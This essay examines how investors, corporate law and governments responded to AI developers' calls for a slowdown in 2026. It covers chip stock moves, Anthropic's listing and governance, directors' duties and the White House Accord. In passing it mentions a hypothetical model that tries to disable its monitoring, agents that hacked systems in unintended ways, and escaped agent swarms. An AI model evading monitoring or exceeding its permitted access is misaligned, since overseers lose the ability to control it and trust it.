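Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate and the cash flow is next year's. Suppose the cash flow is $1 and r is 10%. With growth of 6%, the company is worth $1/0.04, or $25. With growth of 5%, it is worth $1/0.05, or $20. Lowering growth by one percentage point therefore cuts the company's value by 20%, more than twice as much as a full year's delay. Lowering growth by 0.4 points would cut the value by as much as the delay.

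The difference arises because a delay happens once, while slower growth compounds. The company growing at 5% is about 1% smaller than the one growing at 6% after a year, and 17% smaller after 20 years. No real company grows at 6% forever, so the formula exaggerates the effect, but investors who expect many years of rapid growth have the same reason to worry about slower growth.

The formula also helps explain why cloud companies could gain from a slowdown. If a company's growth falls from 6% to 5% but lower spending on new data centres raises its free cash flow by 25%, its value stays at $25. On the rough figures above, Microsoft could have come close to that 25% rise by cutting capex by 10%. A chipmaker whose customers cut their spending loses growth and has no comparable saving.

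Several different expectations could explain the 5.9% fall in chip shares. At the same discount rate, shares would fall that much if investors expected the whole industry's cash to arrive seven or eight months late. They would also fall that much if investors expected growth to drop permanently by a quarter of a percentage point, or saw a 30% chance of a permanent drop of a full percentage point. Analysts raised worries about both delay and lower growth that day. Matt Maley of the brokerage Miller Tabak talked about AI's returns arriving later, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). Emmanuel Cau of Barclays said people were asking whether capital spending would fall or grow more slowly. The fall in prices doesn't show which worry mattered more.

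### From the September fall to the November announcement

The market recovered within a week. On September 21, chip shares led the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite to a record close, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). That was 3% above its level on the last trading day before the essay. A week later, the index had lost some of that gain as the ten-year yield reached its highest level since 2007, but it was still almost 2% above its pre-essay level, based on closing figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026).

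Oil prices and bond yields had fallen by September 21, which would have lifted technology shares anyway, so a rise in those shares doesn't show that investors had decided the slowdown wasn't real. Each extra day in an event study adds more unrelated news and makes the result less reliable.

AI shares then had a much worse autumn. In November the Nasdaq lost 3.8% and the S&P 500 lost 3.1%, their largest November falls since 2008 (정, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 2026). The S&P 500 had now fallen for three months in a row (Expansión, *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo*, 2026). Commentators mostly blamed doubts about whether AI investment would pay off, uncertainty over Nvidia's leadership and the prospect of higher interest rates. Kyle Rodda of the trading company Capital.com attributed the whole October and November decline to fears that weak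 AI revenue would lead companies to invest less.

Anthropic's shares were already trading when it announced its six-week delay on November 30. They rose 15.86% that day to $106.45, their highest close since the company listed, adding about $190 billion to its value. The semiconductor index rose 2.7%, and Nvidia gained 1.4%. 정 reported that some in the market thought stronger safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic, and that there were also signs of bargain hunting.

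This rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the announcement. Anthropic's shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Earlier that week they had dropped below the $83 at which the company first sold them, and other AI shares were recovering too, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Reuters also reported that day that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares of several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12%.

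An event study can do little to separate these causes. Anthropic had traded for only six days before November 30, which is far too few to estimate its beta. Investors who had read Anthropic's October filing also knew about much of the delay when they bought the shares.

The effect of the delay may also have been too small to see. Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before trading began on November 30. If all its future cash arrived six weeks late, its value would fall by about $13 billion, which is small compared with the $190 billion by which its value changed in a day. The true loss could be smaller, because current models keep earning money, or much larger if rivals win customers permanently. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors will abandon a developer as soon as it announces a short delay.

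Disappointing sales at OpenAI caused a larger fall in share prices than the calls for a slowdown had. On December 4, investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter. By late morning, AMD and Broadcom, another chip designer, were down between 7% and 8%, and CoreWeave was down 11%. Nvidia also lost nearly 8%, but it had other problems. Its shares were by then about a third below their closing price on September 14, whereas AMD's were down less than 10%.

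### Whether customers would use the spare capacity

Analysts who play down the effect of a slowdown expect inference to use any capacity that training leaves free. Justin Post and Nitin Bansal of Bank of America thought the calls could hurt investors' mood but still expected strong demand for AI computing over several years. Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears "overblown" and thought a slower build-out could eventually make AI companies more profitable.

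This view had good support in the autumn. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48%. Chittum (2026) called demand for AI "hot" in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. But cloud revenue includes money from developers who rent computing power to train models, so it doesn't measure inference alone.

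Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its computing spending. If it slowed down and used 10% less computing for everything else, those customers would have to use at least 27% more to keep the chips busy. A company growing as fast as Anthropic was in the spring could fill that gap in a few months, but OpenAI would have struggled to do so this autumn, when its revenue stopped growing. Better models also attract new uses, so spare capacity might fill quickly at first and more slowly after a year without a better model.

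In *뉴욕증시, AI 감속론에 반도체주 급락…3대 지수 동반 하락*, 김 reports that David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors argued that investors might want less capital spending. Wagner said profits would fall, but free cash flow would probably improve, and investors might pay more for each dollar of earnings. Alphabet's October results support his argument a little, because its shares fell more than 12% after it reported weaker free cash flow than analysts had expected. However, it also missed their forecasts for profit and revenue.

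### Whether safeguards could make investment safer

Careful development could also make it easier to finance data centres, which have to earn money for many years. A serious accident might lead a government to restrict AI, or customers to stop using it, before the owners had repaid their loans. Suppose investors see a 2% chance each year that this will wipe out an investment. In the formula above, this has about the same effect as adding two percentage points to the discount rate. With growth of 6%, the investment is then worth 1/0.06, or about $16.70, instead of $25. If better safeguards halve the risk to 1% a year, the value rises 20% to $20, which would more than make up for a year's delay.

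The argument only works if investors believe the danger is real and the safeguards reduce it. It also works better for the industry than for a single developer, since a government might restrict every company after one company's accident. There is little market evidence so far. Anthropic's rise on November 30 is consistent with the argument, but it could also have been a simple rebound. Lower interest rates on loans to data centres whose tenants have strong safeguards would be better evidence.

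### Looking for cancelled orders

In September, some analysts doubted there was any slowdown for investors to worry about. Luria pointed out that the developers had not announced a moratorium on training. He thought either everyone would agree to slow down or everyone would race, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of UBS thought the leading labs were more interested in shaping rules they could accept, and she expected AI investment to continue.

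If they were wrong, cloud companies should eventually cancel orders or lower their spending plans. Six weeks after Amodei's essay, the companies had done very little of either. Amazon and Google kept their July forecasts for 2026, and Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies were late delivering capacity, which Microsoft evidently still wanted.

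The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. This brought their total for the year to over $515 billion. To reach the October forecasts, they would have to spend roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third.

This is good evidence that the September calls didn't lead to large immediate cuts, but it isn't a good test of later effects. The companies had ordered most of the equipment for 2026 long before the essay, and their October forecasts came a month before Anthropic announced its delay. Their spending plans for 2027 will be more informative, because the companies can still change many of those orders.

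However, a cut in 2027 wouldn't necessarily be a response to safety concerns. OpenAI is now trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. If its sales remain weak, cloud companies may build less for it even while it trains models as fast as it can. Investors could attribute a cut to a slowdown only if they saw a developer give up capacity that it could afford and that its customers weren't ready to use.

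## What investors can demand of the company

Investors who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares, as many did in September. Making the company reverse its decision is much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law leaves such decisions to the directors. Shareholders can overrule the directors only by replacing them or by convincing a court that they broke their duties. Lenders, suppliers and employees have no such rights, but they can sometimes put more pressure on a company than its shareholders can.

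### Directors' duties in an ordinary company

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of a company's business. Directors have a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company rather than themselves. In an ordinary company they must ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interests, but they can choose how and over what period. A board can accept lower profits now if it thinks an unsafe model would cost the company more later.

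Judges rarely second-guess such choices. Under the business judgement rule, a court presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were helping the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this, the court asks only whether the decision had a rational business purpose. Directors who don't inform themselves before deciding can lose this protection. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. Delaware then let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness.

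Directors can also run a legal risk by openly giving up on profit. The founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, tried to protect its culture of public service from eBay, a minority shareholder. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down one of the measures they took because directors of a for-profit company can't adopt a policy that rejects increasing its value for shareholders. A board is therefore fairly safe legally if it delays a model because an accident could ruin the company, but much less safe if it delays for humanity's sake and expects shareholders never to benefit.

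### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 for companies that want to pursue profit and a wider purpose together. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

Section 365 of the Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. A decision about that balance is lawful if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgement could approve it. The law doesn't set weights for the three, so Anthropic's directors could give safety most of the weight this year and much less next year, and a court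 would probably accept both decisions. PBC status therefore allows a board to slow the company down but does little to make it do so.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 30, a 2% stake would have cost about $28 billion, but about 18,800 shares, worth $2 million, would have been enough. Shareholders can also combine their holdings to meet the threshold. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic is too reckless or too careful can sue under this section, and the same lenient test would apply in either case.

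Courts have decided few PBC cases. Earlier this year a Delaware judge ruled that a PBC up for sale, unlike an ordinary company, doesn't have to get the highest reasonable price, CNA reported. But who controls the votes matters more than the company's legal form. Shareholders with enough votes can still elect directors who want to go faster, and since 2020 a simple majority has been able to turn a PBC back into an ordinary company if the board proposes it.

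### Who controls the votes

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the seven co-founders control that vote because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the voting power. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must agree, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The founders will probably control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, will sit on it.

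According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), public shareholders get one vote per share but can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but their shares have almost no voting rights. If the founders agree on a delay, outside shareholders can't vote it down.

The trust matters more if the founders want to hurry. If its three directors voted to delay a model and the three elected by shareholders voted to release it, the seventh director would decide, and the founders would probably have had a veto over that director's appointment. The trust also can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, a spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust,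 which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders keep their special voting power until fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days and a further 450-day transition has ended. Until then, Anthropic's willingness to slow down depends mostly on its seven founders.

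OpenAI is also a PBC, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation's control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors, not from the size of its stake. OpenAI also adopted a stricter rule than Delaware requires, under which its directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' interests, on safety and security.

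The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can make OpenAI halt the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI accepted this power in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee deliberates in private, so outsiders can't tell how often it has used or threatened to use the power. Stopping a release wouldn't necessarily stop OpenAI from training a better model.

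Legal control of a company can give a board less power than it seems to, as events at OpenAI showed in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors, who had no duty to earn profits, dismissed Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Many owned equity, and the crisis put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

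Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has about three-fifths of the votes there. They hold these majorities through shares that carry ten votes each. Other shareholders therefore can't remove them, whether the founders want to slow down or race. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

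### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June and published its S-1 on October 26. It sold shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That day Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's models were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

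US securities law requires a prospectus to describe the important risks to shareholders, so Anthropic had to explain what caution might cost them. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported a further warning that safety measures might make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. In a September draft, Anthropic said its structure could lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term.

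But investors could also have read the draft as a promise to keep releasing models. Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, though it had said separately that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. thezvi thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound more like a normal business.

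A listed company also has to publish its results, usually every quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so investors will probably notice quickly if the company skips a release. That percentage exaggerates the danger, because many customers who switch to the newest Claude would otherwise have kept paying for the previous one. Still, a manager who expects a weak quarter has a reason to release something before it ends.

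Pay adds to the pressure. Dario Amodei received almost $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options. He and his co-founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, so they personally gain less from a higher share price, though they may still want more money for their causes.

Investors who lose money can sue if the company misled them. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares sold under a misleading prospectus don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, investors usually have to show under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly. A delay alone isn't grounds for such a suit, but investors might have a case if the company hid the delay from them.

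In 2018 Google found that a security flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data, and it kept the problem quiet. Alphabet, its parent company, told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court let a shareholders' lawsuit go ahead, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that has already postponed a model could face a similar lawsuit if it tells investors only that it might postpone one. Anthropic reduced this risk by disclosing in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining.

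OpenAI has chosen to delay its IPO. On September 11, Altman said that with "everything happening with safety" this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He said OpenAI still had much to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. In June, OpenAI had said that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

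Safety may not be the only reason for the delay. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Altman's statement therefore changed the timetable only a little. Friar also said the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility. Garfinkle wondered whether people find it easier to talk about a future catastrophe than about present problems.

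### Pressure without a vote

A private company can avoid quarterly reports, but it may have to satisfy investors each time it needs money. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, on terms that could halve the total if OpenAI didn't reorganise by the end of the year. An investor could attach a similar condition to a sales target or a model release. OpenAI's draft prospectus and many of its agreements with investors are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether any investor has done this. OpenAI is in a weaker position to refuse such a condition than it was in March, because its sales are below target and it has another $20 billion to raise.

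Anthropic has more financial room to slow down. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It also received about $79 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. The total, about $237 billion, is more than three times what it owes for computing and other commitments over the year. A short delay therefore won't force it to raise more money, so in this respect the listing made slowing down easier.

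The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power. When Anthropic grows, they gain as both shareholders and suppliers. They can't order Anthropic to train a model, but they can offer better prices or earlier deliveries to a customer that keeps expanding.

Anthropic's contracts also make it harder to slow down. Once all the capacity it has ordered arrives, it expects to pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer, about $3.1 billion a month, or over $4 billion every six weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Because Anthropic has so many fixed costs, slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its borrowing, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted.

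Lenders often have more power than shareholders once a company is in difficulty. Suppose a loan requires a company to earn at least twice what it pays in interest. If the company pays $2.5 billion in interest and a delay cuts its earnings from $6 billion to $4.5 billion, it no longer meets the requirement, and the lender can demand its money back. Lenders usually agree to wait in return for a fee or spending cuts, and the company may find safety research easier to cut than computing it has to pay for anyway. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so it pays more to borrow than the safest borrowers do.

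Employees also have a financial interest in the share price. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their Anthropic shares from the first day of trading. Most existing shareholders face restrictions that last up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027. Many employees may therefore be able to sell the rest of their shares while the model is still postponed. Employees who worry about AI may still want the delay, even though it could reduce the value of several years' pay for some of them.

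### When a shareholder sues over a delay

Suppose a board delays a model's release by six months because tests show that it sometimes tries to disable its monitoring. The company had expected to earn $4 billion from the model in that time. The directors read the test results, questioned the security team, and had nothing to gain personally from waiting. A shareholder with $5 million in stock sues them for the lost profit.

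In an ordinary Delaware company, the shareholder would have to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company. He would first have to ask the board to bring the claim, or show that the directors couldn't consider it fairly. If the directors then said that a model that disables its monitoring might cost the company more than $4 billion, a judge applying the business judgement rule would be unlikely to question their estimate. The case would probably end before trial. The result would be much the same at Google or Meta, except that founders who opposed the delay could still replace the directors.

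At Anthropic, $5 million of shares would be enough to sue under Section 367, but the shareholder's case would be weaker. The directors could admit that investors might never get the $4 billion back and argue that the danger to other people justified the loss. OpenAI's directors shouldn't weigh the $4 billion at all if the delay concerned safety. A shareholder there would do better to argue that the delay wasn't about safety, perhaps because the model was late and safety was a convenient excuse. Even then, the directors would probably win under the usual PBC test.

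The company's form matters much less if the directors mislead investors, and lying about a delay could cost a company far more than the delay itself. Suppose Anthropic had already decided to postpone its next model but said in its prospectus that the model was on schedule, and the shares later fell to $60. Buyers of the 980 million shares in the offering could claim up to $23 each, or about $22.5 billion in all, and being a PBC would be no defence. They could claim less if other news caused part of the fall.

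Directors can also be sued for neglecting safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Such cases are hard to win, but a board that carefully decides to wait probably faces less legal risk than one that never asks whether a model is safe.

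### Why investors might want restraint

Some shareholders would want a delay for financial reasons. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether Anthropic can grow (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). The damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for Anthropic to insure against. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Its shareholders therefore have reason to want OpenAI and Google to be careful too, though they have no say there unless they also own shares in those companies.

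This argument has a limit, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. An investor who owns shares in only one developer may therefore accept a risk that would be foolish for society.

Investors with holdings across the economy have more to lose from an AI accident than those who own only the developer. Suppose a pension fund has $3 billion in an AI developer and $97 billion in the rest of the economy. Racing would raise the developer's value by 10%, which is worth $300 million to the fund. But it would also add a 1% chance of an accident that wipes out the developer and destroys 40% of the fund's other investments, an expected loss of about $420 million. The fund would be better off if the developer slowed down, while a founder with all his money in the company would expect to gain about 9% from racing. The fund would also gain from racing if the risk were half as large, or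 if faster AI raised the value of its other investments by even 0.2%.

Delaware law doesn't let a diversified fund sue an ordinary company for harming the fund's other holdings. The Court of Chancery rejected such a claim by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, in McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider damage to the wider economy, but the statute leaves them to decide how much weight to give it.

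Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares after it had told them about the postponed pretraining and the founders' control of the votes. This shows that many would accept a cautious company on those terms, but they may have invested because they expected to profit from Claude, not because they wanted the caution. Owners with more diversified holdings may soon join them. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and if it were added, funds that follow the index would have to buy its shares. Those funds could ask Anthropic to be more careful, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

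## Why governments favour speed and how they press for it

Anthropic's founders can outvote the company's other shareholders, but that doesn't protect them from the US government, which can stop buying a company's products, tell contractors to avoid them or block the sale of a model. President Trump and his advisers were hostile when developers called in September for a slower pace. They have also used the government's powers against Anthropic twice this year. Neither dispute was about slowing down, and in the second the government was the more cautious side.

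### The American case for speed

Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight and told his staff to write a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The US federal government published the plan as *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, then Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, wrote in the introduction that its aim was "global AI dominance".

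The plan assumed that the country with the largest AI industry would set the standards everyone else uses and gain the most, both economically and militarily. It therefore told federal agencies to look for rules that hold AI back, to speed up permits for data centres and to bring AI into the armed forces faster. It also aimed to get allies to buy American chips and models so that they would not come to depend on Chinese ones.

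The best argument for this policy is that a slowdown in one country does not remove the danger. If Chinese developers built the most powerful systems first, Americans would face whatever risks those systems carried and have little say in how the developers tested them. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal in war. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help an army break into an enemy's networks or repair its own, so neither side wants to get it second.

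The government also has economic reasons to favour speed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest an amount equal to more than 2% of American annual output this year, though they spend part of it abroad. If they suddenly stopped investing, builders and equipment makers would lose work long before anyone knew whether the pause had made AI safer.

A delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, writes that he joined the field because he expected AI to speed up the search for treatments. If AI leads to medicines that save 100,000 lives a year, getting them a year later means 100,000 more deaths. Someone who wants to slow down can reply that a serious accident might delay medical progress by more than a year, but such an accident is much less certain than the harm from waiting.

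The plan acknowledged that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, which makes the models hard to trust in defence. It called for more research on controlling them and for government tests of their national security risks. But it came out a year before the Hugging Face break-in and did not provide for a slowdown if safety work fell behind.

### Distrust of companies that ask for rules

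In a February 2025 speech in Paris that the Action Plan cites, Vice President JD Vance gave another reason for resisting regulation. When a large established company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Big companies can afford legal and testing costs that would ruin a small competitor. Critics call the result regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

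Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has long made this argument against Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in May 2025 that mass unemployment and losing control of AI were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic was exaggerating them and had an agenda. This August he attacked a proposal for an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He thought it would in practice be a government agency whose approval each model would need before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval.

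He made a more specific objection after Amodei's second essay. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want Congress to regulate models that take 10²⁵ or more calculations to train. Models such as Claude and Gemini take about 100 times as many (10²⁷). A 10²⁵ threshold could therefore cover much smaller companies, including a start-up that downloads a free model of that size and adapts it.

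If Sacks has described the proposal correctly, the criticism is fair, since a threshold of 10²⁶ would still cover the leading developers. But Anthropic didn't invent the 10²⁵ figure, which the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. A law can also exempt small companies directly, as Anthropic points out that bills it has supported do. California, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

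Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter essay, that Amodei's essay also proposes that an agency block models because of what they can do. Few small companies have models that would come near such a limit. So the danger of capture depends heavily on details that Congress hasn't settled, and a badly chosen threshold would be a reason to change the bill rather than give up on having one.

### Trump's response to the September calls

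Trump answered Amodei's first essay within a day. On September 13, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but he also described the people raising the issue as negative forces who were predicting things that would not happen.

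Trump was harsher on Monday, when he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported. In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed a slowdown and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

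Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. His view that the rules would destroy Anthropic and OpenAI contradicts Sacks's argument that the rules would protect the two companies from competitors. They can't both be right about that effect, but either could be right that the rules are a bad idea.

Sacks made a better argument on September 13, when he wrote that he supported a company's decision to slow down if its unreleased models were frightening enough to make it want to, but that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the motive for slowing down was not purely altruistic, because a developer could owe enormous damages if its product enabled a serious cyberattack.

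He is right about a company acting alone. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run without asking the government, and no law prevented it. But Amodei and Altman wanted their rivals to slow down too. Companies that agree to do this among themselves risk breaking competition law, and the government has refused to exempt them. No company can negotiate with China on behalf of the United States, and Altman said that developers would need the government's help with international coordination.

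The liability argument has some merit, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. That caution is useful even if it comes from self-interest. Amodei doesn't seem to be trying to escape liability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that safety needs both regulation and liability. At least in Anthropic's case, this answers Huang's suspicion that companies calling for a slowdown want relief from existing laws.

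### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement about a danger he had called a hoax two weeks earlier. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

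Each company promised to monitor its models during training and after release, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to make an independent committee of its board responsible for getting problems fixed. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, includes a promise to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, something OpenAI's agents had done in July.

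This was a real change from "hoax", and Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But an auditor who visits once a year would see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves.

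The accord doesn't limit how quickly anyone may train or release models, so a company could keep all four promises and still release a stronger model every month. The promises could still have some legal effect, because American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, and a signatory that never hired an evaluator might be accused of doing so. The text also states that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

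On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The new name could cause confusion, because a government programme for "super intelligence" might concern either an ordinary chatbot or the superintelligence that worries Altman and Brockman.

### Talks with China

Trump had met China's leader, Xi Jinping, a few days earlier. Amodei welcomed one result, a hotline that lets the two governments report AI incidents to each other. The governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

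A hotline between two governments is useful if a swarm of agents escapes from one country and attacks computers in the other, since either government could otherwise mistake an accident for an act of war. It doesn't commit either side to developing AI more slowly. But officials who regularly discuss incidents may later find it easier to agree on how to check each other's promises.

The Chinese government has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. It updated its AI safety framework on September 14 to reduce the risk of people using AI against its political system, its ideology or the country's critical infrastructure, but the framework is not meant to hold back developers such as DeepSeek and Z.AI. In its "AI Plus" policy, published in August 2025, the government set a goal of getting AI devices and agents to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027.

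China's refusal to stop is easy to understand whatever its leaders think of the danger, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped today. China might be more interested in an agreement that let it catch up first, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept one.

### How much of the American lead a slowdown would cost

Estimates of the American lead range from about six months to a year. The table shows how much of that lead would remain if every American developer stopped completely while Chinese developers kept advancing at the Americans' previous pace.

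| Estimate | Lead | After six weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, lower figure | 6 months | 4.5 months | China 6 months ahead |
| Epoch AI | 7 months | 5.5 months | China 5 months ahead |
| ChinaTalk | 9 months | 7.5 months | China 3 months ahead |
| Amodei, upper figure | 12 months | 10.5 months | No lead |

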